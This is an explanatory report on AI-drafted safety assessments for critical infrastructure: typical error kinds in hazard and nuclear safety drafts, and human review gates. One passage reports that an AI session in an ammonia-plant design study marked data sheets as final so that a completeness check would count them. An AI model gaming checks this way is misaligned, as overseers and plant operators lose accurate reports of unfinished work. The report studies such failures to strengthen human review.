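# Human review of AI-assisted safety assessments for critical infrastructure: gates, verification, permissions and audit

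## What an infrastructure safety assessment is and where AI enters it

Critical infrastructure means the physical systems that a society cannot do without for long, such as power stations and grids, waterworks, pipelines, chemical plants and airports. Operational technology (OT) is the computers, controllers and networks that run these systems by opening valves, starting pumps and tripping breakers. A fault in OT can cause physical harm, for example by putting too much chlorine into drinking water, whereas a fault in an office computer usually leads to lost data or time.

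Engineers distinguish safety from security. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) with eight partner agencies in seven countries, uses "safety" to mean physical safety and "security" to mean the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. A plant needs both, because someone who breaks into a controller can operate the valve it controls.

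Broadly, a safety assessment is a structured search for the ways a plant can cause harm, written up so that somebody can act on the findings. Its form depends on the industry and the kind of harm.

### The hazard and operability study

In the process industries, the common form of safety assessment is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team of people who know the plant, led by a chair, works from the piping and instrumentation diagrams, the operating procedures and charts showing which alarm triggers which action. They divide the plant into sections, called nodes, and record the purpose of each. They then apply guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to flow, pressure, temperature and other relevant conditions at each node. Combining "no" with "flow" gives the deviation "no flow", which, as Alhadiyah of Petrochemical Industries Co. in Kuwait explains, could point to a failed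 pump or a blocked line. The team asks what might cause the deviation, what its consequences would be and what safeguards already exist. Where the safeguards look inadequate, the team recommends more, such as an interlock (a device that automatically blocks an unsafe action), operator training or a different control strategy. A study of a large plant can take weeks or months.

The result is a worksheet in which each row describes one deviation. Managers use it to decide what to spend money on, and other engineers later use the safeguards it lists to estimate how likely an accident is. If the row for a chlorine line lists a low-flow alarm that an electrician disconnected two years ago, the estimate counts protection that does not exist, and nobody fits a replacement. Listing a hazard that does not exist usually does less harm. The plant buys an interlock it did not need and has one more device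 that can fail.

### The nuclear safety basis

A nuclear safety basis is the set of documents in which an operator argues that a facility is safe enough to build or run. It uses the design, site data and accident analyses to describe the hazards, the systems that control them and the limits the plant must stay within. The US Department of Energy calls its version a documented safety analysis. A company that wants to build a commercial reactor sends comparable material to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) as part of its licence application.

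The regulator is the most important reader of a safety assessment. In the NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation* (2026) for the Long Mott Generating Station, a four-reactor plant proposed for Texas, the staff found "reasonable assurance" that the final design would keep an adequate margin for safety, and recommended that the Commission make the safety findings a construction permit requires. They based this judgment on a preliminary design and the applicant's submissions. At this stage there is no plant to inspect, so little outside the documents could reveal an error in them.

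Gaps in a safety assessment cause delays because each one prompts a question from the regulator. Dave (2026), in *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, drew on more than 1,200 documents from advanced-reactor applications and found that such exchanges (requests for information, audits, confirmations) dominate the process. Dave's slides compare the reactor developer NuScale's experience around 2020, $500 million and seven years, with a goal of $10 million and a year and a half. A missed hazard is more serious than a delay because it may be built into the plant. An operating limit that is too strict reduces the plant's output for decades, while one that is too loose lets the plant run outside its safety margin.

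### The OT security assessment

A cybersecurity assessment examines how an attacker could make the plant malfunction. The assessors start by listing the networked devices, their software versions and their connections, often following the industrial security standard IEC 62443. They then produce a ranked list of weaknesses and repairs. Rockwell Automation, a vendor describing its own work, says it assessed six sites of one of the largest US water utilities in under 30 days and delivered an inventory, a prioritised repair plan and material for the board.

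Boards and managers are the typical users of a safety assessment. Kiss, Savaliya and colleagues point out in *Critical Infrastructure Risk Assessment* that the people who decide on the results usually have a background in economics or finance and have to grasp the problem quickly. They are poorly placed to notice a wrong technical finding. The data that goes into an assessment is also often poor. Software that only listens to network traffic misses silent devices, and software that probes devices can shut them down, so many operators accept an inventory they know is incomplete. SecurityWeek reports that 21% of industrial security leaders have a complete inventory of their operational technology (OT), while 88% call their security programmes mature.

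Technicians who act on a false finding repair something that works, sometimes during an outage scheduled for the repair. If the assessment misses a weakness, an attacker may find it before the operator does. According to Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026), US officials warned in August 2026 that hackers were using an AI-generated script against a common type of infrastructure device that had played a key role in a series of attacks on US water systems.

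### What AI now drafts

All three kinds of assessment involve a lot of reading, cross-referencing and filling in tables, which language models do fast. A first pass is the draft assessment that an AI produces before any expert has judged it.

*Automated HAZOP from STID and Simulation*, from the Norwegian energy company Equinor, describes software that collects plant documents, extracts nodes and safeguards, and connects them to a simulation of the process. The software then jams a valve, trips a pump or cuts the cooling in the simulation, each time on a fresh copy, and records what happens to pressure and temperature. It uses the results to fill in worksheet rows with cause, consequence, safeguards, a recommendation and references to the source documents. Equinor describes the result as preparation for a chaired team and "not an automatic approval mechanism". Other studies gave the model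 less input. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues had four models each write dozens of pages from a single diagram. In *AI-assisted HAZOP*, Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) used careful prompting to draft a study of a portable water production system, then gave the draft to system experts.

In a prominent nuclear case from March 2026, an AI tool from the company Everstar converted a preliminary safety analysis for a generic gas-cooled reactor into 208 pages of licence application in one day, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Department of Energy Unleashes AI to Reduce Reactor Licensing Timelines* (2026). A team of people typically needs four to six weeks. An expert who reviewed the pages called them "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document", meaning a respectable first version,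 in Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026). The department intends to have AI write drafts and to shift experts to refining and reviewing them.

Operating plants are also adopting AI, for the more modest job of searching documents. In August, the company Atomic Canyon and three industry bodies announced that their Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) was available across the US fleet. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) names Constellation, the country's largest nuclear operator, among its users. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* reports that NIVA answers plain-language questions using regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports, which an author of a safety document would otherwise search by hand. By October, according to an *IEEE Spectrum* report quoted in Slashdot's *How the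 US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), nearly all 94 US reactors had received an offer to bring AI into their operations, and most had accepted.

The regulator has its own tools. The NRC's *How We Are Using AI* lists a text retrieval and generation system already in use for licensing and oversight, with the proviso that AI does not replace professional judgment. An NRC official said in June that the technology was cutting months off licensing reviews, as Graham (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*, reported. So a model may help to write an application and another may help to examine it. (Anyone looking for newer US documents on this should search for "super intelligence", the term that the NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) adopts for the same technology under a presidential order of September.)

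In OT security, the published examples are more experimental. *Exploratory Qualitative Comparison of Human Expert and AI-Based IEC 62443 Risk Assessments*, a January 2026 preprint, compares initial risk assessments of one system by a language model and an expert team. Anthropic reports that researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used its model Claude to emulate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant in far less time than a human expert would have needed.

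### Ways a draft can be wrong

A first pass consists of draft findings. Each is a single claim, such as a hazard, a weakness or the identification of a device, that nobody has yet accepted or rejected. A false positive is a draft finding that reports a problem where none exists. A false negative is a real problem that the draft leaves out, so a reviewer has no entry to examine, as they would with a false positive. Some false positives come from hallucination, in which a model fabricates a plausible but false answer or piece of data. Others occur when the model correctly reads an outdated drawing.

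How far to trust a finding depends on the base rate, meaning how common the problem is. Suppose 10 of a network's 1,000 devices have a certain weakness, and a tool catches 90% of the weak devices but wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. It reports 9 real weaknesses and about 50 false ones, so roughly 15% of its findings are true. If 100 of the devices had the weakness, the same tool would report 90 real weaknesses and 45 false ones, and two thirds of its findings would be true. This is why CISA and its partners tell operators to compare the number of false positives with the base rate of true ones. A vendor's accuracy figure is a poor guide to how many findings will be true at a plant where problems are much rarer than they were in the vendor's test.

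The most important distinction is between reviewing a text and verifying a fact. Reviewing means checking whether the text is complete, consistent and in line with good practice. To verify a draft finding, someone checks it against evidence that does not come from the AI, for example by opening the cabinet, reading the setting or testing the alarm. A text can pass review and still fail verification. Nuclear News reports that Everstar's tool still needed work on telling a parameter's safety limit from its normal operating range, and a sentence that confuses the two can read as smoothly as a correct one. The expert who judged the 208 pages could compare them with a generic design and its documents, but had no reactor to check them against. The cover of *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project*, the slides Austin (2026) showed to an NRC symposium, has a notice that clearly labels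 every screenshot "UNVERIFIED OUTPUT".

### Between drafting and deciding

In their joint guidance of December 2025, CISA and its partners write that "ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety" and that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT) environments. Their reason is that a model can hallucinate, and an operator who acts on false output may create unsafe conditions or damage equipment. The guidance is voluntary and deals mainly with AI that operators build into their OT, whereas a tool that writes assessments can work on exported documents without connecting to the plant's systems.

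The agencies' guidance is fairly clear about decisions but permissive about drafts. The agencies expect companies to use language models on the business side, potentially with data exported from the OT network. For AI that only gives advice, they suggest feeding its recommendations into the existing process for approving changes. That would put a human in the loop, meaning that work cannot proceed past set points without a person's decision. Someone who only receives a copy is not in the loop. But the guidance does not specify what this person should check in a 200-page assessment, what evidence to check it against, or how much time the job needs.

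This gap matters because a draft already contains many small decisions about where one node ends and the next begins, which causes are credible, which risks rank as low and what to leave out. Equinor evidently agrees, since its instructions require a competent team to verify the node boundaries, the causes, the independence of the safeguards and the final ranking. If the team signs without doing that work, it has left the safety decisions to the model.

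Senior engineers have always signed what junior engineers drafted, but a junior engineer who spends five weeks on a safety analysis learns the plant in the process and can answer when the senior asks about a particular valve. When AI produces the draft in a day, nobody gains that knowledge. However, a tool that cites a source for each claim and lists the information it could not find, as Everstar's does, may make the draft quicker to check than one written by a person. The operator could also use the weeks saved on writing for verification, but whether that happens depends on how it organises the review.

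### A fictional water works

In a hypothetical case, a water works has 300 networked devices, including pump controllers, chlorine analysers, level sensors and operator screens. Its managers ask an AI for a combined hazard and security assessment. The first pass contains 120 draft findings, sorted by how bad the consequences would be if each finding were true. Thirty of the findings are false, but the team does not know how many are false or which ones.

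| Consequence | Draft findings | True | False | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | 12 | 8 | 40% |
| Medium | 40 | 24 | 16 | 40% |
| Low | 60 | 54 | 6 | 10% |
| All | 120 | 90 | 30 | 25% |

The draft's average accuracy is misleading because error rates differ between low-consequence and serious findings. A manager who spot-checks a few low-consequence findings, which are the most numerous and probably the easiest to check, will find that about nine in ten are correct and may conclude that the draft is reliable. But two in five of the findings that could justify shutting down a pump or rebuilding part of the network are wrong. Accepting the whole draft would mean acting on 30 false findings, while rejecting it would mean losing 90 true ones, 12 of them serious.

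The AI also missed some real problems at the works. These are not in the table, so a team could judge all 120 findings correctly and still not find any of them.

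## What AI first passes get right and wrong

The time the water works needs to check its 120 draft findings depends on the kinds of mistakes the AI made. A reviewer can catch a wrong pressure by checking a drawing, but has to know the plant to notice a hazard that belongs to a different one. Experiments on AI-drafted safety analyses show which mistakes are common. Most of these experiments are small, and many used models that are now well out of date, so they are a better guide to the kinds of error than to the error rate.

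### A nuclear safety chapter in Idaho

The most detailed account comes from Idaho National Laboratory, a US government nuclear research centre. In *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) had an AI tool write the opening chapter of a preliminary safety analysis, which describes the plant and its site and outlines the case that the plant is safe. The chapter covered a hypothetical reactor, a generic gas-cooled high-temperature design, in a real test facility called DOME. The facility is inside the containment structure of a former experimental reactor and is for testing reactors that produce up to 20 megawatts of heat.

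The tool was a pre-release Microsoft product running OpenAI's gpt-4o, a model from May 2024, because the laboratory's government cloud allowed nothing newer than the GPT-4 series. It used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software cuts the source documents into chunks, converts each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the chunks closest to the request. The model then writes from those chunks and its instructions. The sources included descriptions of DOME's systems, hazard and failure analyses, and design documents for the generic reactor. The standard settings were chunks of 1,200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) that overlapped by 180 tokens, with at most four chunks from any one document.

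These settings changed the content of the draft. When the team lowered the relevance threshold for chunks from 80% to 20%, the draft added decontamination facilities and secondary control centres. Many nuclear sites have these, but the team could not clearly trace them to the project's documents. At 100%, the draft omitted the wind and snow loads. With no overlap between chunks, it covered the reactor building well but did not reliably reach the cooling structures. The team reports repeat runs for only one of the five settings it varied, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Still, a reviewer who does not know the settings cannot tell what they filtered out.

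Nuclear safety analysts then read the chapter and found systems from other types of reactor. These included emergency core cooling and control by boric acid, which operators of water-cooled reactors dissolve in the coolant. The generic gas-cooled design relies on neither. One analyst objected to a stated power of 600 megawatts, thirty times what DOME can host, and guessed that the tool was generalising from larger gas-cooled reactors. Another thought the chapter didn't need to mention hydrogen production.

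The analysts also found that the chapter lacked much of what it should have included. It contained few numerical parameters and did not make clear each system's safety classification. Some values, such as the shutdown margin (how far the control system can push the reactor below a chain reaction), did not exist yet because the design was unfinished. Others were in the source folder, but in tables and diagrams that the retrieval software could not read. A reader cannot tell from the draft which of these reasons explains a missing value. The analysts also found leftover instructions and bits of conversation between the tool's AI agents, which are easy to spot.

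To see how much of this was due to using an old model, the team also gave two chatbots the prompt for one section, on the plant's major structures. It scored each answer from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent).

| Criterion | Microsoft tool (gpt-4o) | ChatGPT (gpt-5.2) | Claude (Sonnet 4.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Technical semantics | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Completeness | 3 | 3 | 5 |
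| Traceability and citation | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Average | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5 |

The design document limits leakage from the containment to 5,500 cubic centimetres per second at a set test pressure. Both chatbots reported this correctly, but the Microsoft tool gave 10,500, which no source supports. ChatGPT's answer left out the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down when something goes wrong. The answer still scored 5 for factual correctness, because leaving out the system did not make any of its statements false.

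Claude's answer described the protection system in detail, and the newer models clearly did better, but a score of 5 does not mean an answer is free of errors. The passage Sinha Roy and colleagues quote to show Claude's technical detail describes a system in which two out of four channels must agree, then places three channels in separate racks. The fourth may be somewhere else, but a reviewer would have to check the design description to find out. The scores also come from a single section, and the safety analysts' comments concern only the chapter written with gpt-4o.

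The study's best-known figure, a saving of about 50% in the time needed to produce the document, is the reviewers' estimate. The study later calls this reduction "demonstrated", but it timed neither writing a chapter by hand nor correcting the AI-drafted one. The prompts were written by people who were not nuclear safety specialists, without the analysts' help, and the tool's function for checking a whole document wasn't working. A better-run project might save more time, or it might save less if checking takes longer than the reviewers assumed.

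### The Everstar trial

The 208 pages that Everstar's tool wrote in a day for the Energy Department were about a reactor from the same national programme. According to Nuclear News, the tool worked from three safety analyses that experts had already written, one each for the Idaho site, the reactor and DOME. Its task was easier in one respect, because it was adapting existing safety text, whereas the Idaho tool worked largely from design documents. Experts had also written instructions for every step, which required the AI to state only what it could cite and specified which regulation each passage had to address and how the AI should check its own output.

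There is little public evidence on the quality of AI first passes, mainly one expert's favourable verdict that a department spokesperson relayed. It includes no count of errors. The spokesperson attributed the gaps in the draft to its preliminary sources and called them "not a failure of the tool". That defence is reasonable, but the reviewer still has to fill the gaps.

Citations do not prevent the one weakness that the department described, which is confusing safety limits with normal operating ranges. Suppose a water works normally keeps chlorine between 0.5 and 1 milligram per litre and must never exceed 4. If a draft gives 1 as the safety limit, operators will shut down a healthy plant. If it gives 4 as the top of the normal range, they may run close to the safety limit and think it is normal. Both numbers appear in the plant's documents, so a reviewer who follows the citation will find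 the figure there, but will notice the mistake only by reading what the figure is for.

### Worksheets that look like an expert's

An AI-drafted HAZOP worksheet can closely resemble an expert one even when most of its scenarios are invalid. Lee and colleagues gave four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, a Llama model and a Gemini model) the same prompt and compared the worksheets with one that experts had prepared. All four scored above 86% for similarity, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios, depending on the model, made sense as descriptions of the process. Gemini produced the most scenarios, averaging 34.3 per worksheet, of which about 7 to 13 would have been valid at those rates.

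The two results are compatible because "the valve fails open and the tank overflows" and "the valve fails closed and the tank overflows" differ by only one word. HAZOP worksheets are repetitive, so a model that has learned their vocabulary will score well on text comparisons even if it gets such details wrong. Lee and colleagues also found that the safeguards were mostly procedural, such as telling an operator to check something. Procedural safeguards are easy to suggest for any plant, whereas an interlock has to fit the equipment.

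Better prompts may help. In their water production study, Fulford and colleagues split the task into steps, asked the model to write out its reasoning and supplied worked examples. System experts then judged the output's coverage, accuracy and usefulness, which is a harder test than checking whether it resembles a reference. *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models* (Seldon, 2025), presented at the same symposium, compared AI-drafted hazard analyses and safety requirements with experienced engineers' work.

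Comparisons of AI first passes with good reference answers are scarce because few such answers are available. In *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation*, Liang and Sin report a workflow that writes about 200 worksheet rows in 20 minutes. They relied on experts' opinions of the rows because few industrial HAZOPs are available for comparison. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each row would need nearly 17 hours to check all 200.

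*HARNESS* (2025) describes a system that writes hazard reports for Energy Department work. GPT-4 compared 20 of the reports with their work plans and gave them 5 out of 5 for accuracy, 3 for completeness and 3 for specificity. The paper concludes that retrieving documents "effectively prevents unsupported claims", but the Idaho tool also retrieved documents and still nearly doubled a leak rate. A model given only the report and the work plan cannot check whether either matches the site. The lower scores for completeness and specificity are more believable, if only because they agree with what human experts have found elsewhere.

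### Methods that the model only half follows

Each step of a safety method uses the results of the step before it, and a draft can have the right headings even if the model skipped the steps. Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025), in *From Checklists to Chatbots*, tested this with human reliability analysis, which estimates how likely operators are to make mistakes in an emergency. They asked Claude Opus 4.1 to invent two accidents in which a steam generator tube breaks, and then to analyse the operators' tasks with a method that the NRC developed. The model had no plant documents. Two experts in the method reviewed the analysis.

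The accidents were technically coherent, with realistic instrument readings and procedures. The analysis was much weaker. It listed possible human failures without the narrative, timeline and task analysis that the list should have been based on. It mixed in terms from other methods and called some failure modes "dominant" although nobody had calculated any probabilities. Hildebrandt and Arigi also noticed that two pressure set-points in the scenario, 1,865 psi for emergency injection and 585 psi for isolating the steam lines, might not belong to the same plant design. Each number looks plausible on its own, so a reviewer who checks facts one at a time would probably miss this.

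Models have similar trouble with STPA, a method that looks for unsafe control actions, which are commands that become dangerous when a controller gives them, withholds them or gets the timing wrong. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA and another method designed for whole systems. Neither model treated the system as a whole or followed up on its own earlier answers. An analysis done this way can easily miss hazards that arise between two working components, which are the reason for using these methods. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) gathers earlier results that point in the same direction. In one experiment, 64% of a model's hazard analysis responses contained something useful, and in another, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT proposed.

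### Getting the severity wrong

A draft can describe a hazard correctly and still rank it at the bottom of the list. The largest test of this comes from the car industry, where the hazards are different but the rating exercise is much the same. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,000 cases from industrial projects. In all of them, certified engineers had analysed the same malfunction, an engine or motor driving the car forward without a command, across many traffic situations. For each case, the engineers rated how severe the harm would be, how often the situation occurs and how well people could avoid the harm. A table in the industry standard converts these three ratings into a risk class, from QM, which requires no special safety measures, through A, B and C up to D.

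Wu and colleagues tested nine models on 1,000 of the cases: GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and V4-Flash, two sizes of Qwen3.5, GLM-5.1 and MiniMax-M2.7. They ran each model twice with the same few solved examples, and in one run also asked it to reason step by step. In 16 of the 18 runs, the answers scored above 0.9 out of 1 for naming the people at risk. Wu and colleagues say the models often produce plausible hazard narratives, but the best score for matching the experts' chain of events from malfunction to accident was 0.2. In one example, experts described a car on a downhill road hitting a vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model's answer put the car on a straight road and left out the distance. Slope and distance both affect whether a driver can stop in time.

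The models did worse on the risk classes. The best result, from GPT-5.5, was a macro-F1 of 0.261. F1 combines how many of a class's members the model finds with how many of its assignments to that class are right. Macro-F1 averages this over the classes, so a rare and serious class counts as much as a common one. Wu and colleagues applied the standard's table mechanically to the models' three ratings, so the errors came from the ratings. Rating how well people could avoid the harm was a particular bottleneck. On this rating, a few simple rules based only on whether there was a driver and how far away the other party was beat 13 of the 18 combinations.

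Asking for step-by-step reasoning made the models more likely to underrate a case, which is the dangerous kind of error. With solved examples alone, they put 14.9% of the cases in classes A to C into QM, where they would get no special safety measures. With written reasoning, this rose to 41.0%. A reviewer would probably still find the answers with reasoning more convincing.

A machinery-safety test of six models (Claude Opus, o3-mini, o4-mini, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-Reasoner) had better results. The models had to assign each hazard one of five performance levels, based on severity, frequency of exposure and the possibility of avoiding harm. The machinery scale has only two values for each of these inputs, so there is less to judge. When the prompt stated the standard's rules, accuracy was nearly perfect on hazards phrased in the standard's own terms and remained good on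 engineers' free descriptions. When the models reasoned freely, results varied and tended to overstate the risk, whereas the car models often rated too low, so the direction of the error is hard to predict. Models seem to follow a rating rule well enough but make mistakes when the rating depends on working out what would happen in a real incident.

### A model from late 2026

Most of these experiments used models that are at least a generation old, so newer models may no longer make the same errors. The best recent evidence is *ChemE-as-Code* (Schweidtmann, November 2026), in which agents running Claude Opus 5.5 designed an ammonia plant from a written brief. The main stage took 60 sessions over about 27 hours and produced a working simulation, piping diagrams, equipment lists, a layout and a HAZOP. The model cost $224 to run for the whole design, including about $12 for the HAZOP.

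Parts of the result go well beyond the worksheets of the earlier studies. The row on overheated furnace tubes lists a high-temperature alarm as a safeguard but gives it no credit, because the alarm depends on the same controller whose failure causes the overheating. A good HAZOP chair would raise this kind of point. Everything in the worksheet is still a proposal, since no HAZOP team has met and no independent engineer has reviewed the design.

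Separate sessions of the same model reviewed the design and recorded 2 high, 39 medium and 52 low findings. Some were real engineering errors. Heat exchangers with a large pressure difference between their two sides had no provision for a burst tube, and the design used heat-transfer values for gas near atmospheric pressure in a loop running at 150 bar. A reviewing session also found that another session had marked data sheets as final so that a completeness check would count them. Schweidtmann points out that the designer and reviewer were the same model, so the findings show what the model catches in its own work. The reviewer would probably miss an error caused by a gap in the model's knowledge.

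Schweidtmann also tested the project's 466 automatic rules, which compare the files with one another, by planting faults. The rules caught all 19 faults he had written with the rules in mind, but only 4 of the 12 written by a separate AI session that had not seen the rules. Five of the others, including a relief valve set above its vessel's design pressure, produced only a notice that something had changed. The remaining three, including a valve altered to fail open, produced nothing. The rules also missed all four values that were absurd but consistent with the other files, such as a pressure wrong by a factor of ten.

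In a final test, an agent raised the plant's output by 20%. The rule checks then found no errors, although the agent had not enlarged any pipes and the flow in 36 of them now exceeded the design velocity. The agent's report listed this, but a manager who looked only at the error count would have thought the larger plant was ready. Late-2026 models evidently make fewer crude mistakes, and those that remain are harder to find with simple checks.

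### Different answers on different days

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can produce different assessments. *From hallucinations to hazards*, a 2026 paper in *Safety Science*, tested a model on safety-critical scenarios in three separate runs. According to *AI in HAZOP*, an account of the research by the engineering consultancy SynergenOG, the model answered about as often in each run, but the quality of its analysis varied. Its hazard identification scores changed between runs, and its reasoning about causes was both poor and unpredictable. Checking only that the model gave answers would not have revealed these problems.

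Software can remove much of the randomness in AI drafts. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for STPA that fixes the model's temperature, which controls how much chance affects word choice, and the seed, the number from which the random choices start. The tool gave stable results with models from five vendors, listing between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. The paper also reports that an encouraging result from the team's earlier, less controlled experiments disappeared when they repeated the work with fixed settings. Fixing the settings makes a draft repeatable, including its mistakes. This repeatability holds only for one version of one model, so a change of model means testing the process again.

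The first version of the tool compared runs by matching item labels. It reported total disagreement between models because they had used different names for the same controllers. Comparing the words still missed many matches, and comparing by meaning found 43 to 61 percentage points more.

### Five kinds of error

The errors in these experiments fall into five kinds: wrong specifics, plausible generic content, omissions, misjudged severity and instability between runs. A reviewer needs something different to notice each kind.

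Wrong specifics are false values, names and set-points, like the leak rate of 10,500. To catch one, the reviewer needs the relevant page of the current source document and enough knowledge to tell whether the draft describes the number correctly. Automatic file comparison helps when two files disagree, but not when the wrong value has spread to all of them, or when the source document is out of date and the value can only be checked against the equipment.

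Plausible generic content is true of many plants but not of the one being assessed. At the water works, for example, a draft finding might describe leaking chlorine gas cylinders when the site doses with a liquid. Site documents often don't expose this kind of error, since few drawings list what a plant does not have. Reviewers therefore need to know the site or have someone at hand who does. Requiring the tool to cite a document from this plant for every claim also helps, because a general standard or textbook will support almost any generic sentence.

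To find omissions, reviewers need a list that someone made without using the draft, such as an equipment inventory, the last hazard study or an incident log. The team at the water works could list which of its 300 devices the draft never mentions and ask why. It also needs to know which files, tables and drawings the tool failed to read. The tool that Tetteh and colleagues built reveals some gaps by creating a blank entry for each of the four ways each control action can be unsafe, which the model must fill in or justify leaving blank. This works only for controllers that are already on the list. Siddique argues that nobody can verify before a system goes into service that an analysis has found every way the system could cause harm, so a team can reduce omissions but can't confirm that none are left.

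To spot a misjudged severity, a reviewer needs to see the separate ratings behind the final grade and the assumptions behind each rating. For example, a draft might rate a broken chlorine alarm as low risk on the assumption that an operator is on site at night. A reviewer who checks only whether the alarm is broken will accept the finding, and someone who knows the night rota can catch the error only if the assumption is written down. The error is more serious than it looks because low-rated findings tend to get the least experienced reviewer and the least time.

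A reviewer with only one AI draft can't tell whether the findings would change if the model ran again. Checking this takes at least one more draft made from the same documents and settings, a record of which model wrote each draft, and a way to match findings that have the same meaning but different wording. A finding that appears in only one draft deserves a closer look. Agreement between drafts is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that reads the same outdated drawing twice will probably make the same mistake twice.

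## Dividing the work and placing the review gates

Errors in an assessment do more damage the earlier they enter. If an AI names the wrong maker for a pump controller, everything it later writes about that controller's weaknesses and repairs will be about a different product. An operator can limit the damage by splitting the assessment into stages and putting review gates between some of them. A review gate is a point where work stops until a named person has checked it against stated criteria.

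### Seven stages and who drafts them

Assessors worked in stages long before AI. Gunter's *Three Reports, One PCAP, and What AI Discipline Actually Looks Like* describes the usual order for OT security, and hazard studies follow a similar one. (Gunter runs Insane Cyber, which sells an OT assessment platform, so the post is partly an advertisement.) The team first decides which sites and systems to cover, with what evidence and for whom (the scope). It then lists the devices (the inventory), maps how they connect (the architecture) and agrees on the few events the plant most needs to prevent (the worst consequences). It writes findings, rates their severity and recommends repairs only after these steps. Each stage uses the output of earlier ones. Gunter complains that an unsupervised AI model will rate the severity of a fault in a device it hasn't confirmed exists.

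The AI can draft the inventory, the architecture and the findings, because these take a lot of reading and it can cite a file for each entry. People should write the scope, because it records decisions that aren't in any document, such as which sites the managers want covered.

They should also list the worst consequences before they see the AI's suggestions. At the water works this might take an afternoon, and the list might include a chlorine overdose, a loss of pressure across the town and untreated water in the supply. A team that starts from the AI's list will probably edit that list instead of thinking about its own plant. This is one form of automation bias, people's tendency to rely on automated output instead of looking for evidence themselves. Once the team has its own list, the AI can propose additions.

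The AI can suggest the separate severity ratings and write down the assumptions behind them, but a person should set the final severity class. The AI can also draft recommendations, but only for findings that people have accepted. Otherwise reviewers will spend time on repairs for faults that don't exist.

*From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* gives some evidence for working in this order. In the tool it describes, a model expands a short account of a system into a description and a set of requirements, then proposes hazards only after people have reviewed the description. In one limited manufacturing case, the hazards were better than those from an off-the-shelf model and the experts spent less effort than in traditional workshops, but the results were less complete than what experts produced alone. The tool also looked up safety knowledge in stored documents,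 so the checkpoints may explain only part of the improvement.

### Five gates

A gate after every stage would slow the assessment. Gates are most useful where later stages reuse a result without anyone checking it again. For a plant like the water works, five gates are probably enough, with one covering inventory and architecture because the same people can check both.

| Gate | What must be present | Who checks | Criteria for passing | On failure |
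|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Sites, systems, intended readers, available and missing evidence | Plant manager | The manager agrees with what the assessment will leave out | The team rewrites it before the AI gets any files |
| 2. Inventory and architecture | Device list and connection map with sources; list of files the AI could not read | Control engineer, with a site technician | All 300 devices appear, each with cited evidence or marked unknown; no unknown device can send commands to the chlorine dosing | The AI redrafts the faulty part, and the team reopens whatever relied on it |
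| 3. Worst consequences | The team's own list, with the AI's additions marked | Operations supervisor | Each event names the equipment that could cause it, and that equipment is in the inventory | The team completes the list, or reopens gate 2 if equipment is missing |
| 4. Findings | Every draft finding with its evidence and the explanations the AI rejected | An engineer who knows the equipment | The evidence supports the finding; each worst consequence has a finding or a written reason for having none | The engineer rejects the finding, sends it back or marks it unresolved |
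| 5. Release | Severity ratings, recommendations, list of work not done | Lead assessor | No recommendation relies on a rejected or unresolved finding; maintenance staff can do the work in a planned outage | The faulty recommendation goes back, and the others can proceed |

Each role in the table needs a named person. Deciding where the gates go is separate from deciding who has the authority to sign and what happens when two experts disagree.

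The criteria should be specific enough that two people would usually reach the same answer. For example, "All 300 devices appear in the inventory" is better than "The inventory is adequate", because a reviewer has to count the devices to confirm the first, but a reviewer in a hurry can agree to the second without opening the file.

A gate also needs an outcome between pass and fail. If the technician can't reach six devices until the next outage, the inventory can pass with six open items, and every finding about those devices stays provisional. The NRC has done something similar in licensing by issuing safety evaluation reports with open items.

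The AI has already completed a first pass for the water works without stopping for review between stages. The team can still apply the gates in order. It should extract the device list and connection map from the draft, check them first, and return any finding that relies on a wrong entry before an expert spends three hours on it.

### One approval at the end

If an expert only approves or rejects a finished report written by the AI, the scope, device identities and severity ratings have already shaped every page by the time the expert opens it. The expert can easily correct a sentence but will find it much harder to tell the managers that the inventory was wrong and the work should start again. Many operators will prefer this arrangement because it is simpler, but Gunter calls it review, as opposed to a human in the loop, and wants human input to be "structural, not terminal".

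Gunter supports this with an experiment in which his company ran three AI-assisted assessments on the same recording of network traffic from an infrastructure site. About 80% of the application data used a port that the standard analysis software couldn't match to a protocol. Each run confidently attributed the port to a different vendor. Only the run that was right had checked whether the port appeared in that vendor's official list. A gate after the inventory that required this check would have caught both wrong answers before the AI recommended repairs to the wrong product.

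The same recording also showed that the facility had functions the team had missed at the start, which changed which regulations applied and how severe several findings were. This example shows both how an early error spreads and that a scope can pass its gate and still be wrong, so gates have to be easy to reopen. All of this is one vendor's account of one recording, and the experiment compared ways of running the AI rather than testing gates against a final approval.

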